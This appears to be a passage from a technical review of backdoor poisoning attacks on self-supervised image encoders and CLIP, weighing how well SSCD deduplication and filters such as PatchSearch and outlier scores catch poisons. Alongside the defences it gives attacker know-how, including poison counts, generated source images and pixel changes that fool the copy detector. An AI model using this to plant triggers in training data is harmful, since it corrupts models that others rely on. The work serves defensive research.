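The extra objects would not weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder succeeds more often with more reference images. It works only if the finished classifier recognises at least some of the reference objects as the target class, and a larger set makes that more likely. They warn that three objects may fail if they mostly show features that several classes share. In the improved version, CorruptEncoder+, they added further photographs of the target class while keeping the number of poisons the same. For pet breeds, the results were:

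| Further photographs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% |
| 1 | 79.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 97.9% |

Noisy Alignment, which uses as many target-class pictures as poisons, succeeded 65% to 97% of the time on ImageNet-100, depending on the training method. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* also reports that on CIFAR-10, success stopped rising at about 1,000 different target-class pictures, but at only about 200 different pictures carrying the trigger. The pictures that carry the trigger can show anything, so target-class pictures are harder to find.

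Distinct photographs are harder to find for some classes than for others. ImageNet alone has about 1,300 photographs of each of its categories, but photographs of rarer subjects can be scarce. When Zhang and colleagues repeated SSL-Backdoor, the shared-trigger attack, on pets and flowers, the datasets could not always supply 650 pictures of the target class, so they used some pictures several times. Poisons made from the same photograph would probably match, so deduplication would have removed some of that batch.

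Attackers also need more pictures to target more classes. Noisy Alignment still succeeded 92.7% of the time with four target classes at once, but at about 650 poisons per class, it would need roughly 2,600 target-class pictures. An attack on a collection the size of DINOv2's could need tens of thousands if success depends on the proportion of poisons rather than their number. If a few hundred poisons are enough at any scale, one person could collect the pictures in a few days.

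Published photographs are the cheapest source, but the pool or a benchmark may already contain the originals.

### Image generators as a source of pictures

An attacker could also generate the pictures. *Fake & Square* (2025), a study of encoder training with synthetic data, describes generating 130,000 images to match the classes of ImageNet-100, or about 1,300 per class. That is twice the number needed for a batch of 650 poisons, so an attacker could generate enough.

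Variety is harder to judge. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained classifiers on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 10.76 percentage points higher when they guided the generator with image representations instead of class labels. They attribute the gain to better image quality and better coverage of the variety within each class. With a large enough generated set, the classifier was 2.0 points more accurate than one trained on real photographs.

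So generated pictures can be varied enough to teach a network what a class looks like, though a generator given only a class label seems to produce a narrower range. Generated pictures may also work as reference images, since a network trained on them recognised real photographs. No published study appears to use generated pictures of a target class as encoder poisons.

Generated pictures probably rarely match photographs already in the pool. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes a test set that pairs generated images with training images. About 25 pairs are near-duplicates and about 200 share only a style, because near-duplicates are rare and hard to get from modern generators. If that holds generally, an attacker who generates images avoids both risks of using published photographs.

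But that comparison is between a generated picture and a training picture. How many poisons survive depends on how often two generated pictures match each other, which none of these studies measured. The random-graph model for reused objects gives an idea of how rare such matches would have to be. If each of 650 poisons had its own generated picture, chaining would leave about half of the poisons if one pair in 650 matched, and about 35 poisons if three pairs in 650 did.

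Those are low rates, and pictures from one generator could plausibly exceed them. Aubin and colleagues found that SSCD tends to match pictures made from one template, and a generator that tends to draw Rottweilers in one pose on one kind of lawn might produce pictures that nearly share a template. Anyone with a generator and a copy of SSCD could measure this, which would show whether deduplication still makes it hard for attackers to produce varied poisons.

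### Poisons that each carry part of a picture

SilentBadDiffusion, an attack on image generators, spreads the shared content across the batch so that no poison contains all of it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. Their hypothetical attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants a generator to reproduce it in order to sue the developer.

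The attack software lists the main elements of the target picture, about five on average, and cuts each one out. It then writes captions that mention the element and has an image generator paint a new scene around it. A model trained on these images and captions learns to connect each phrase with its element. When a prompt contains all the phrases, the model tends to put the elements back together. The software also checks each poison with SSCD and replaces any that resemble the original too closely.

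Wang and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the original was above 0.5. When poisons made up 10% of a small training set, 33% of generated images were copies if the targets were Pokémon pictures and 48% if they were pictures made with Midjourney. About 118 poisons produced copies 25% of the time among 5,000 clean images, but 1.1% of the time among 60,000. The proportion of poisons clearly mattered here, unlike in Carlini and Terzis's experiments with 300 poisons.

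For each target, Wang and colleagues also recorded the similarity between the original and its closest poison. The average was 0.44 for the Pokémon pictures and 0.43 for the Midjourney pictures. The closest clean image in the Pokémon set was on average more similar to the original, at 0.49. Both poison averages are below DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 and slightly below the 0.45 it uses for benchmarks, although some individual poisons presumably scored above 0.45.

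These measurements show that the poisons do not resemble the original, but deduplication also compares the poisons with one another. With about five elements and 118 poisons, roughly 24 poisons share each element, the same kind of reuse as in CorruptEncoder. Two poisons that share an element could therefore be very similar to each other, even though neither resembles the original.

In the geometric model of composites, if an element has weight *v* in the original and *w* in each poison, a poison's similarity is √(*vw*) to the original and *w* to another poison. The table gives the values of *w* that fit a measured similarity of 0.44.

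| Element's weight in the original | Similarity of two poisons that share the element |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 |

An element that contributes a quarter of the original's embedding could therefore produce poisons that match one another at MONET's threshold of 0.75 but not the original. If all the poisons with the same element matched, deduplication would leave about five of the 118. Wang and colleagues tested a similar reduction in a set with 10,000 clean images. Copies fell from 15.7% of generated images to 6.9% with half of the poisons and to zero with six. The comparison is imperfect because six poisons chosen at random might leave out an element, but it suggests that deduplication could stop this attack if the poisons match one another.

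The attack does not transfer directly to encoders trained without captions, because they take no prompt and produce no picture. The attack relies on phrases to label the elements, and on the generator's ability to combine them when given a prompt.

An attacker could still show a different part of the target object in each poison, such as a paw in one and an ear in another. Encoders already learn from crops that contain only part of an object, so such poisons might work, but Wang and colleagues' results are no evidence that they do. But, as in their work, an attacker can run the same copy detector as the collector before uploading anything, because SSCD is public.

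### Small changes aimed at the copy detector

All of these estimates assume that SSCD scores poisons as it would ordinary pictures. But an attacker with access to the network can also look for small pixel changes that alter its output.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, measured how well embedding networks withstand such changes. Their design for a watermark that anyone could check but nobody could forge needed an embedding that stays reliable even when an attacker knows exactly how it works. They paired each photograph from a copy-detection collection with a heavily edited copy and with a randomly chosen different photograph. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a photograph and its edited copy get a higher similarity than two different photographs. The AUC is 1 for a perfect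 detector and 0.5 for guessing.

On unaltered images, the best versions of SSCD and DINOv2 had AUCs of 0.986 and 0.990. Fairoze and colleagues then altered the images so that copies would score as less similar and different photographs as more similar. Although no colour value changed by more than 2% of its range, SSCD's AUC fell to 0.057, meaning that different photographs scored higher than copies about 94% of the time. They used a basic, general-purpose attack and expect that one tailored to a particular network would be more effective.

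So a low SSCD similarity is weak evidence that two images are unrelated if someone has tried to lower it. It is harder to tell from the AUC how much this would help a poisoner, because the AUC combines two effects and only pushing copies apart would help poisons stay in the collection. The AUC also measures how pairs rank against each other, not how many fall below 0.6.

The result applies to an attacker who has the exact network. That is realistic when a collector uses a published version of SSCD, as Aubin and colleagues did for MONET, but less so when the collector trains a private network. Websites may also resize and recompress an image before a crawler downloads it, which could partly undo the attacker's fine adjustments. Chaining also makes the task harder, because the changes would have to work on nearly every pair of poisons that share an object.

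DINOv2 withstood the same changes noticeably better than SSCD, but this is weak evidence for using it to find duplicates instead, because the different photographs in this test were random ones, which are easy to tell apart. On the harder data that Lu and colleagues used, DINOv2's predecessor was a much weaker copy detector than SSCD.

### Compression and faint triggers

Compression can also damage the trigger itself if the trigger is faint, because it discards fine detail, which many faint triggers consist of. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) points out that attackers usually test poisons as raw pixels, while real collections consist of compressed files.

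They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10. FTrojan adds a weak pattern to the image's frequencies, BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels and WaNet warps the picture slightly. All three have high success rates on uncompressed images. After compression, with two common classifier networks, the rates were:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 13% | 11% |
| BppAttack | 44% | 13% |
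| WaNet | 78% | 17% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give a rate of about 10%. These networks learned from labelled images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the figures may not hold for encoders or full-size photographs. A pasted square or a cut-out object should survive ordinary compression much better, because it does not depend on fine detail.

Li, Chen and Chen also show that attackers can adapt. When the attacker planned for the compression step, the success rates of the three older attacks recovered to between 91% and 98%, depending on the attack and the network. On a set of traffic signs, however, resaving the images as JPEGs cut the adapted FTrojan's success rate to between 11% and 26%, while an attack designed around compression from the start still succeeded 73% to 97% of the time. Attackers do not usually control every later resave, so the less adaptable triggers may fail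 on the open web even when the attacker has planned for compression.

Encoder training is another obstacle because it blurs and recolours the images. CTRL, the attack with a faint colour pattern, did much worse in the tests reported with Noisy Alignment than in its developers' own tests. It succeeded less than 5% of the time on ImageNet-100 with each of the four training methods. On CIFAR-10, removing the blur from training raised its success rate with MoCo v2 from 11% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues, who used a stronger version of the trigger, measured success rates of 18% to 35% on four tasks.

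Making a trigger faint does not help a poisoned image get past deduplication, because the copy detector should still match the image to its clean original. Compression may also erase a faint trigger.

### Images whose survival depends on one another

When a pipeline removes duplicates, whether it keeps one image can depend on whether the pool contains a similar image from someone else. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* shows how an attacker can use this dependence to learn whether a particular picture was in a training set. The attack leaks private information rather than creating a backdoor, but whether a poisoned image is kept can also depend on other images in the pool.

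In the simplest version, the attacker plants one exact copy of the target picture with a wrong label. The deduplication software compares only the images, so it ignores the difference in labels. If the target was in the original data, a delete-all rule, which removes every member of a duplicate pair, deletes both pictures. If the target was absent, the planted copy stays and the classifier learns its wrong label. The attacker then shows the picture to the trained classifier. If the classifier does not give the wrong label, the target was probably in the original data.

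The researchers tested this on 250 targets from CIFAR-10, with classifiers trained on a random half of the training set plus the planted images. The attack identified 98% of the targets that were present and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that were absent. At the same false-positive rate, the best earlier attack with one planted copy identified 4% of the targets without deduplication. Under a rule that keeps one of two identical images, the new attack identified only 41%, because the planted copy often survived even when the target was present.

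To do better under a keep-one rule for near-duplicates, the researchers planted eight images that each matched the target but did not match one another. This is possible because similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next. Let *t* be the target's embedding, and let each planted image have the embedding

$$z_i = a\,t + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u_i$$

where the directions $u_i$ are at right angles to *t* and to each other. Each planted image then has a similarity of *a* to the target, but two planted images have a similarity of only *a*². The experiment used a different embedding network and a threshold of 0.9, at which the planted images would score about 0.81 with one another. With eight of them, the attack found 90.4% of the targets at the same false-alarm rate. At DINOv2's threshold of 0.6, the corresponding value is 0.36.

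This arrangement is equivalent to the geometric model of composites, with *w* equal to *a*². Poisons that share a cut-out object on unrelated backgrounds can therefore end up in this arrangement even if the attacker doesn't deliberately adjust them.

The outcome depends on the deduplication rule. The table shows the case of eight planted images arranged around one clean picture. If a rule depends on an order or a choice, that order or choice is random.

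| Rule | Clean picture absent | Clean picture present |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every image that has a match | All eight planted images stay | Nothing stays |
| Keep one image per duplicate group (DINOv2) | All eight stay | One image stays, and it is the clean picture one time in nine |
| Keep an image unless it matches one already kept | All eight stay | One time in nine, only the clean picture stays. Otherwise, all eight planted images stay and the clean picture goes |

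DINOv2's duplicate groups are much less favourable to the attacker than the rule in the last row. Every planted image links to the clean picture, so all nine are in one group even though the planted images do not match one another. The limit of 64 neighbours makes little difference, because the clean picture should be among the nearest neighbours of every planted image. Likewise, if 650 poisons matched one source picture but not one another, at most one would stay if the dataset included that picture, and all of them would stay if it did not. The attacker cannot be sure whether the picture will be included, since anyone could have posted a copy.

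The 98% figure does not apply to DINOv2. The attack needs wrong labels, and an encoder like DINOv2 trains without labels. It also depends on the developer training on every image left after deduplication. Most of the images that remained in DINOv2's pool never entered the final collection, so the absence of a planted image would be weak evidence of what the pool once contained.

The researchers thought real thresholds were unlikely to be below 0.8, because lower ones would discard too many distinct pictures. DINOv2 and MONET both use lower thresholds, although thresholds for different embedding networks are not directly comparable. A slightly unpredictable threshold would not prevent the attack either. When the attacker's guess was off by 2%, about six of the eight planted images still remained after deduplication if the target was absent. The researchers still recommend deduplication, because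 repeated data carries a greater privacy risk.

### When clean images disappear

A poison can replace its own clean original. Through chaining, a planted image can also join two unrelated clean pictures into one group of duplicates, and the pipeline then keeps only one of the three.

Ordinary collages can also have this effect. In the geometric model, an even mixture of two unrelated pictures links them at DINOv2's threshold but not at MONET's. The next table gives the limits for any embedding that uses cosine similarity, assuming unrelated pictures have a similarity of zero.

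| Match threshold | Most unrelated pictures that one image can match | Images needed to join two unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 3 |

One planted image can cause deduplication to remove only a few unrelated pictures. Linking many such pictures into one group at a threshold of 0.6 would take about one planted image per picture. An attacker could not remove a noticeable share of a pool of more than a billion images this way, but a narrow category with a few hundred pictures would be more exposed.

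Pictures that already resemble one another are easier to join. At a threshold of 0.45, any number of photographs can match one central picture even if their similarity to one another is only about 0.20. An attacker does not have to plant the central picture, since a typical photograph of a common scene could serve the same purpose. This may help explain why DINOv2's relative deduplication deleted about a third of the pool. Distinct clean pictures made from one template can match one another directly, without a central picture.

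The loss is worse in relative deduplication, where an image that links a clean photograph to a benchmark picture would make the pipeline delete the whole group, including any poisons in it. The attacker would therefore benefit only if the main batch of poisons was elsewhere.

It is unclear whether removing clean pictures of the target class would strengthen a backdoor, but one experiment is weak evidence that having few of them at least doesn't weaken it. Tejankar and colleagues added poisoned pictures of a single dish to ImageNet-100, which probably contained few clean pictures of that dish. The attack succeeded more often than their attacks on ordinary ImageNet-100 classes did on average. However, the dishes also differ from those classes in other ways, and the test images showed only food, so the higher success rate may have nothing to do with the shortage of clean pictures.

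## Filters that could catch what deduplication misses

Deduplication probably misses most poisons that share only a small trigger, and it may miss many that share a cut-out object. To catch more of them, a collector could loosen the threshold for a match, compare parts of images as well as whole ones, or add a filter designed to detect poisons directly. Direct filters do better in tests, but most need an encoder already trained on the suspect images.

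### Lowering the match threshold

Lowering the threshold requires no new software. In the geometric model of composites, a threshold of 0.45 would catch two poisons that share an object with a weight of one half, while DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 would miss them.

It would do much less against a shared trigger. If the trigger has a weight of 0.05, two poisons reach a threshold of 0.3 only when their base photographs have a similarity of at least 0.26, so the pipeline would be matching the photographs rather than the trigger.

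Lowering the threshold also removes legitimate images, even well above 0.6. At MONET's threshold of 0.75, the two bar charts made from one template already count as copies, as do the two quotation cards. Aubin and colleagues consider removing such images counterproductive, because they help an image generator learn to draw text. Losing them would presumably also hurt an encoder meant to read charts, forms or screenshots.

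Below 0.75, the losses spread to ordinary photographs. The pairs that Aubin and colleagues inspected in that range included different pictures of the same scene, kind of object or visual theme. Chaining makes this worse, because a threshold of 0.45 applied to the whole pool might merge much of it into a single group and keep only one image from that group.

A collector could add a second test to keep falsely matched images, but the obvious tests would also keep poisons. *Institutional Books* removed images only when both SSCD and a hash identified them as copies. That rule would keep the bar charts, whose 64-bit hashes differ in 20 bits, but probably not the quotation cards, whose hashes differ in four. It would also keep most poisons that share an object, because their different backgrounds change their hashes. Aubin and colleagues suggest reading the text in text-heavy images before deciding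 whether they are copies. An attacker could respond by printing different words on each copy of a poison.

### Comparing parts of images

Pizzi and colleagues describe a usual copy-detection process with two stages. A search over embeddings produces a shortlist, and a slower check then verifies each candidate. SSCD was built only for the search. The check often uses local descriptors, which are short codes for small, distinctive spots such as corners. If many spots in one image reappear in the other in the same arrangement, the two images probably both contain part of the same source image. The winning systems that Papakipos and colleagues analysed also compared pairs of images after a first search.

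As their developers describe them, the DINOv2 and MONET pipelines stop after the search. Adding the check would let a collector use a low threshold for the shortlist without deleting everything on it.

This should work well against reused objects. Every spot on a cut-out dog's face reappears in the other poisons made from it, whatever the background. The search would probably also return the pair as a candidate, since a similarity of 0.50 is higher than many MONET images have with their nearest neighbour. With 217 poisons per object, a poison's list of 64 neighbours might consist almost entirely of other poisons.

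*D²LV* (2021), a copy-detection method, cuts crops from both images and compares each crop with the whole of the other image. It also uses an object detector, trained on automatically generated examples, to find pasted pictures. Suppose the dog fills most of a crop from one poison and has a weight of 0.9 there, but a weight of 0.5 in a second poison. In the geometric model, the similarity between the crop and the second poison is 0.67, compared with 0.50 between the two whole images.

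However, *D²LV* stores 19 embeddings for each reference image, so DINOv2's pool of 1.3 billion images would require searching about 25 billion embeddings. Checking only the shortlist would take less computation but still be slow. DINOv2's search produced about 83 billion candidate pairs, and at an assumed one millisecond per pair, checking them all would take 160 processors about six days. The whole original process took less than two days. A higher cut-off for the shortlist would greatly reduce the checking time.

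A shared trigger is much harder to find because it has few distinctive spots and dominates a crop's embedding only when the crop fits it closely. If software divides a 224-pixel image into a three-by-three grid, a 50-pixel trigger fills at most 45% of a cell and usually straddles several.

The larger problem is that the pair may never reach the check, because the search returns only the 64 closest images. Two poisons made from unrelated photographs have about the same SSCD similarity as the photographs themselves, so in a pool of a billion images, a great many others will be closer to each poison than its partner is. Local comparison would be more useful for matching a trigger poison to its clean original. Pizzi and colleagues note that simple methods based on distinctive spots reliably identify an image after an edit to only a small part of it.

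Even a perfect search for shared patches would flag too many images to delete, because unrelated web images share logos, watermarks, emoji and app buttons. A shared patch is dangerous only if it changes what the encoder does.

### Searching for patches that act like triggers

Tejankar and colleagues built a filter called PatchSearch to test for exactly that. It has to start with an encoder trained on the poisoned collection, because only such an encoder responds to the trigger. The software then works through four steps:

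1. It sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. Poisons tend to land together, because the encoder has learned to respond to the trigger they share.
2. It takes an image and finds the 60-pixel square that contributed most to placing it in its cluster. It pastes that square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the same cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
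3. It scores two random images per cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until none are left. This covers about 6% of the images.
4. It pastes the 20 highest-scoring squares onto training images, trains a small classifier to recognise them, and removes every image in the collection that the classifier flags.

When the SSL-Backdoor attack poisoned 0.5% of a vision transformer's training images, PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisons, missing about eight of 650. It removed 1,567 images, more than half of them clean. After the model was retrained on the remaining images, the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. On a collection with no poisons, the filter still removed about 5% of the images, again with little effect on accuracy.

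Other researchers have had more trouble with it. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, ran the published code on the same kind of network, attack and poison rate. They also tested their own variant, PoisonCAM, which instead finds the suspicious square by covering random squares of the image and checking whether the image then changes cluster.

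| Test | Poisons found | Images removed | Share of removed images that were poisons | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 98.8% | 1,567 | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| PatchSearch, Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 12,808 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| PoisonCAM, Qian and colleagues | 98.7% | 1,571 | 49.3% | 0.7% |

Some clear failures don't show in the second row's averages. With laptops as the target class, the attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time after filtering. With Rottweilers, only 3 of the 100 highest-ranked squares contained the trigger, though the final classifier still stopped the attack. PoisonCAM's results nearly match those first reported for PatchSearch, so the two papers differ mainly on how reliably PatchSearch works, and neither explains the gap.

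PatchSearch seems to depend heavily on its last step, a classifier. *DEFUSE* reports a case in which PatchSearch found 23.1% of SSL-Backdoor poisons without the classifier and 98.3% with it. Training the classifier in that case used 10,000 images known to be clean, which someone collecting images from the web may not have.

In PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues also assume that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object, which excludes a faint pattern like CTRL's. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports that PatchSearch found only about half of that attack's poisons, even though they contain a patch. The attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time with one training method and 77.1% with another. The filter also fails if the first encoder has barely learned the backdoor, so for one of their weaker encoders, Tejankar and colleagues had to reuse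 the dataset they had cleaned with the vision transformer.

Nobody seems to have run PatchSearch on a collection the size of DINOv2's, which has 142 million images. Scoring 6% of them with 1,000 test pastes each would take more than eight billion encoder runs. The sampling would also have to change, because with 1,000 clusters, each would hold about 142,000 images. Even if all 650 poisons fell into one cluster, they would make up less than 0.5% of it, and two random picks from it would nearly always miss them.

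A change to training may be more worthwhile than a filter. Tejankar and colleagues also tried i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop from one training image onto another. It doesn't require training an encoder first, and it removes no images. On the vision transformer, it cut the attack success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting a black box instead had little effect, so the benefit doesn't come from covering part of the image. They suggest that crops from other images push the encoder to rely on the whole image instead of one small region.

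### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues found a different sign of poisoning in CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions. In a poisoned model's embedding space, the poisons had unusually few close neighbors. Deduplication seems to rely on the opposite pattern, since a copy detector looks for images that lie close together.

Their method draws a random batch of 2,048 training examples and measures the distance from each image's embedding to its 16th-nearest neighbour, written k-dist with *k* = 16. It then compares that distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

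$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here *q* is the image under test and NN*ₖ*(*q*) is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'. A score of 3 means the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour is about three times what it is for those neighbours. A second version of the score, called DAO, also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

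Poisons score high partly because the batch is small. A poisoned CLIP model places all images with the trigger in one region, far from clean images. That region would be crowded in the full collection, but at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 poisons on average, so a poison is the only one in its batch about four times in five. Its nearest neighbours are then all distant clean images.

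The more important difference is in the embeddings. Huang and colleagues use a model that has learned the backdoor, so it gives the trigger more weight than anything else in the picture and can place poisons close together. SSCD was not trained on the poisons and probably ignores the trigger, so it can place the same images far apart, among ordinary photographs. Running the outlier score on SSCD embeddings would therefore probably not reveal trigger poisons.

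The table shows how well the score separated poisons from clean images, measured as the chance that a poison scores higher than a clean image. Guessing would give 50%.

| Poisons | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, with the caption changed to the target | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Small patch, only on images whose caption already named the target | 97.1% | 71.5% |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 99.9% | 88.4% |
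| Three triggers with different targets | 98.7% | 86.2% |

The attack in the second row is the most similar to SSL-Backdoor, since both put the trigger on real pictures of the target class. The low figure for the vision transformer may partly reflect a weak backdoor, because that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that a collector can use a ResNet-50 to find the poisons and then train any other network on the cleaned collection.

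Because poisons are so rare, even an excellent score flags mostly clean images. For the patch in the first row, a cut-off that catches 95% of the poisons with ResNet-50 also flags 0.25% of clean images. In a collection of 2.3 million pairs with 230 poisons, it would flag 218 poisons and about 5,750 clean images. Even so, when Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained, most attacks fell below a 1% success rate and accuracy hardly changed. They think accuracy held up because many of the removed images were useless anyway, such as placeholders that websites show when a picture is no longer available.

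Scoring all of Conceptual Captions took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or one processor-hour. The collector also has to train two models, one to produce the embeddings and a final one on the cleaned data, and each took about 100 processor-hours.

The method appears not to work for encoders trained without captions. *DEFUSE* tested it on several attacks, using a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. The method scored 0.96 on a CLIP backdoor but 0.52 on SSL-Backdoor and 0.47 on CTRL. DINOv2 and its successors learn without captions, so a collector preparing data for them can't count on this filter.

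### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues found the 798 birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions by ranking the images by DAO score and checking the top of the list by hand. These pictures made up about 0.03% of the collection, three times the poisoning rate at which their deliberate patch attack succeeded every time.

To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would pull any picture's embedding towards that caption. They adjusted both the pattern and a mask that set where it covered the picture, penalizing masks that covered too much of it. The resulting patterns worked 92% of the time on their own model and 99% of the time on the public one, which came from the OpenCLIP project and was trained on the Conceptual 12M dataset.

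A search like this can produce a strong pattern even where there is no backdoor, so Huang and colleagues ran it twice more with a caption about great white sharks. Those patterns worked 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison supports their conclusion, but some of the difference may arise because the cake search started from a real cake picture and the shark searches started from random values.

No one has reported running a copy detector on these pictures. If they differ mainly in the number on the cake, SSCD would probably match them as it matched MONET's bar charts, and keeping one per group would reduce the 798 pictures to one or a few. GPIC's rule would do the same if the scores pass 0.90. A text-aware rule of the kind Aubin and colleagues suggest might treat each number as new content and keep one picture for each. SSCD's insensitivity to text would help here, although it also makes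 collectors lose good charts.

This would be fairly easy to check. Conceptual 12M was one of MONET's sources, and Aubin and colleagues publish an SSCD embedding for every image they kept. Anyone with one of the cake pictures could use these embeddings to count how many of the others remain in MONET, although its resolution and watermark filters, rather than deduplication, may have removed some of them.

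Both kinds of filter should also flag the cake images. A random batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one of them on average, so each appears isolated when its outlier score is computed, while a copy detector that searches the full collection should find hundreds of close neighbours.

### Checking images before any training

PatchSearch and the outlier score both need an encoder that has already learned the backdoor. Gupta and Passerone propose a detector for pipelines like DINOv2's that doesn't need one, so a collector could run it at the same stage as deduplication. It passes each image through ImageBind, a public encoder, and gives the embedding to a simple classifier that labels the image normal or poisoned. On a set of 500 normal and 500 poisoned images, the best version made no errors on the held-out images, even when it had trained on only a tenth of the set.

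Gupta and Passerone made the poisoned images in these tests with PGD, though, which adds small, calculated changes to an image's pixels so that a classifier gets it wrong. They also tried 100 images from each of two related methods, and the detector did well on one and less well on the other. None of the images were backdoor poisons, and none had a pasted trigger or a cut-out object. A coloured square on a dog photograph leaves nearly all of the picture unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a classifier trained on pixel noise to flag it.

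Gupta and Passerone's detector might be more useful against attackers who add noise to mislead the copy detector. Fairoze and colleagues fooled SSCD by changing colour values by at most 2% of their range, whereas Gupta and Passerone used a limit of 0.1, which is 10% if the values run from 0 to 1. Gupta and Passerone's detector would have to recognise noise about five times weaker than the noise it was trained on, or a collector would have to retrain it on examples made with SSCD.
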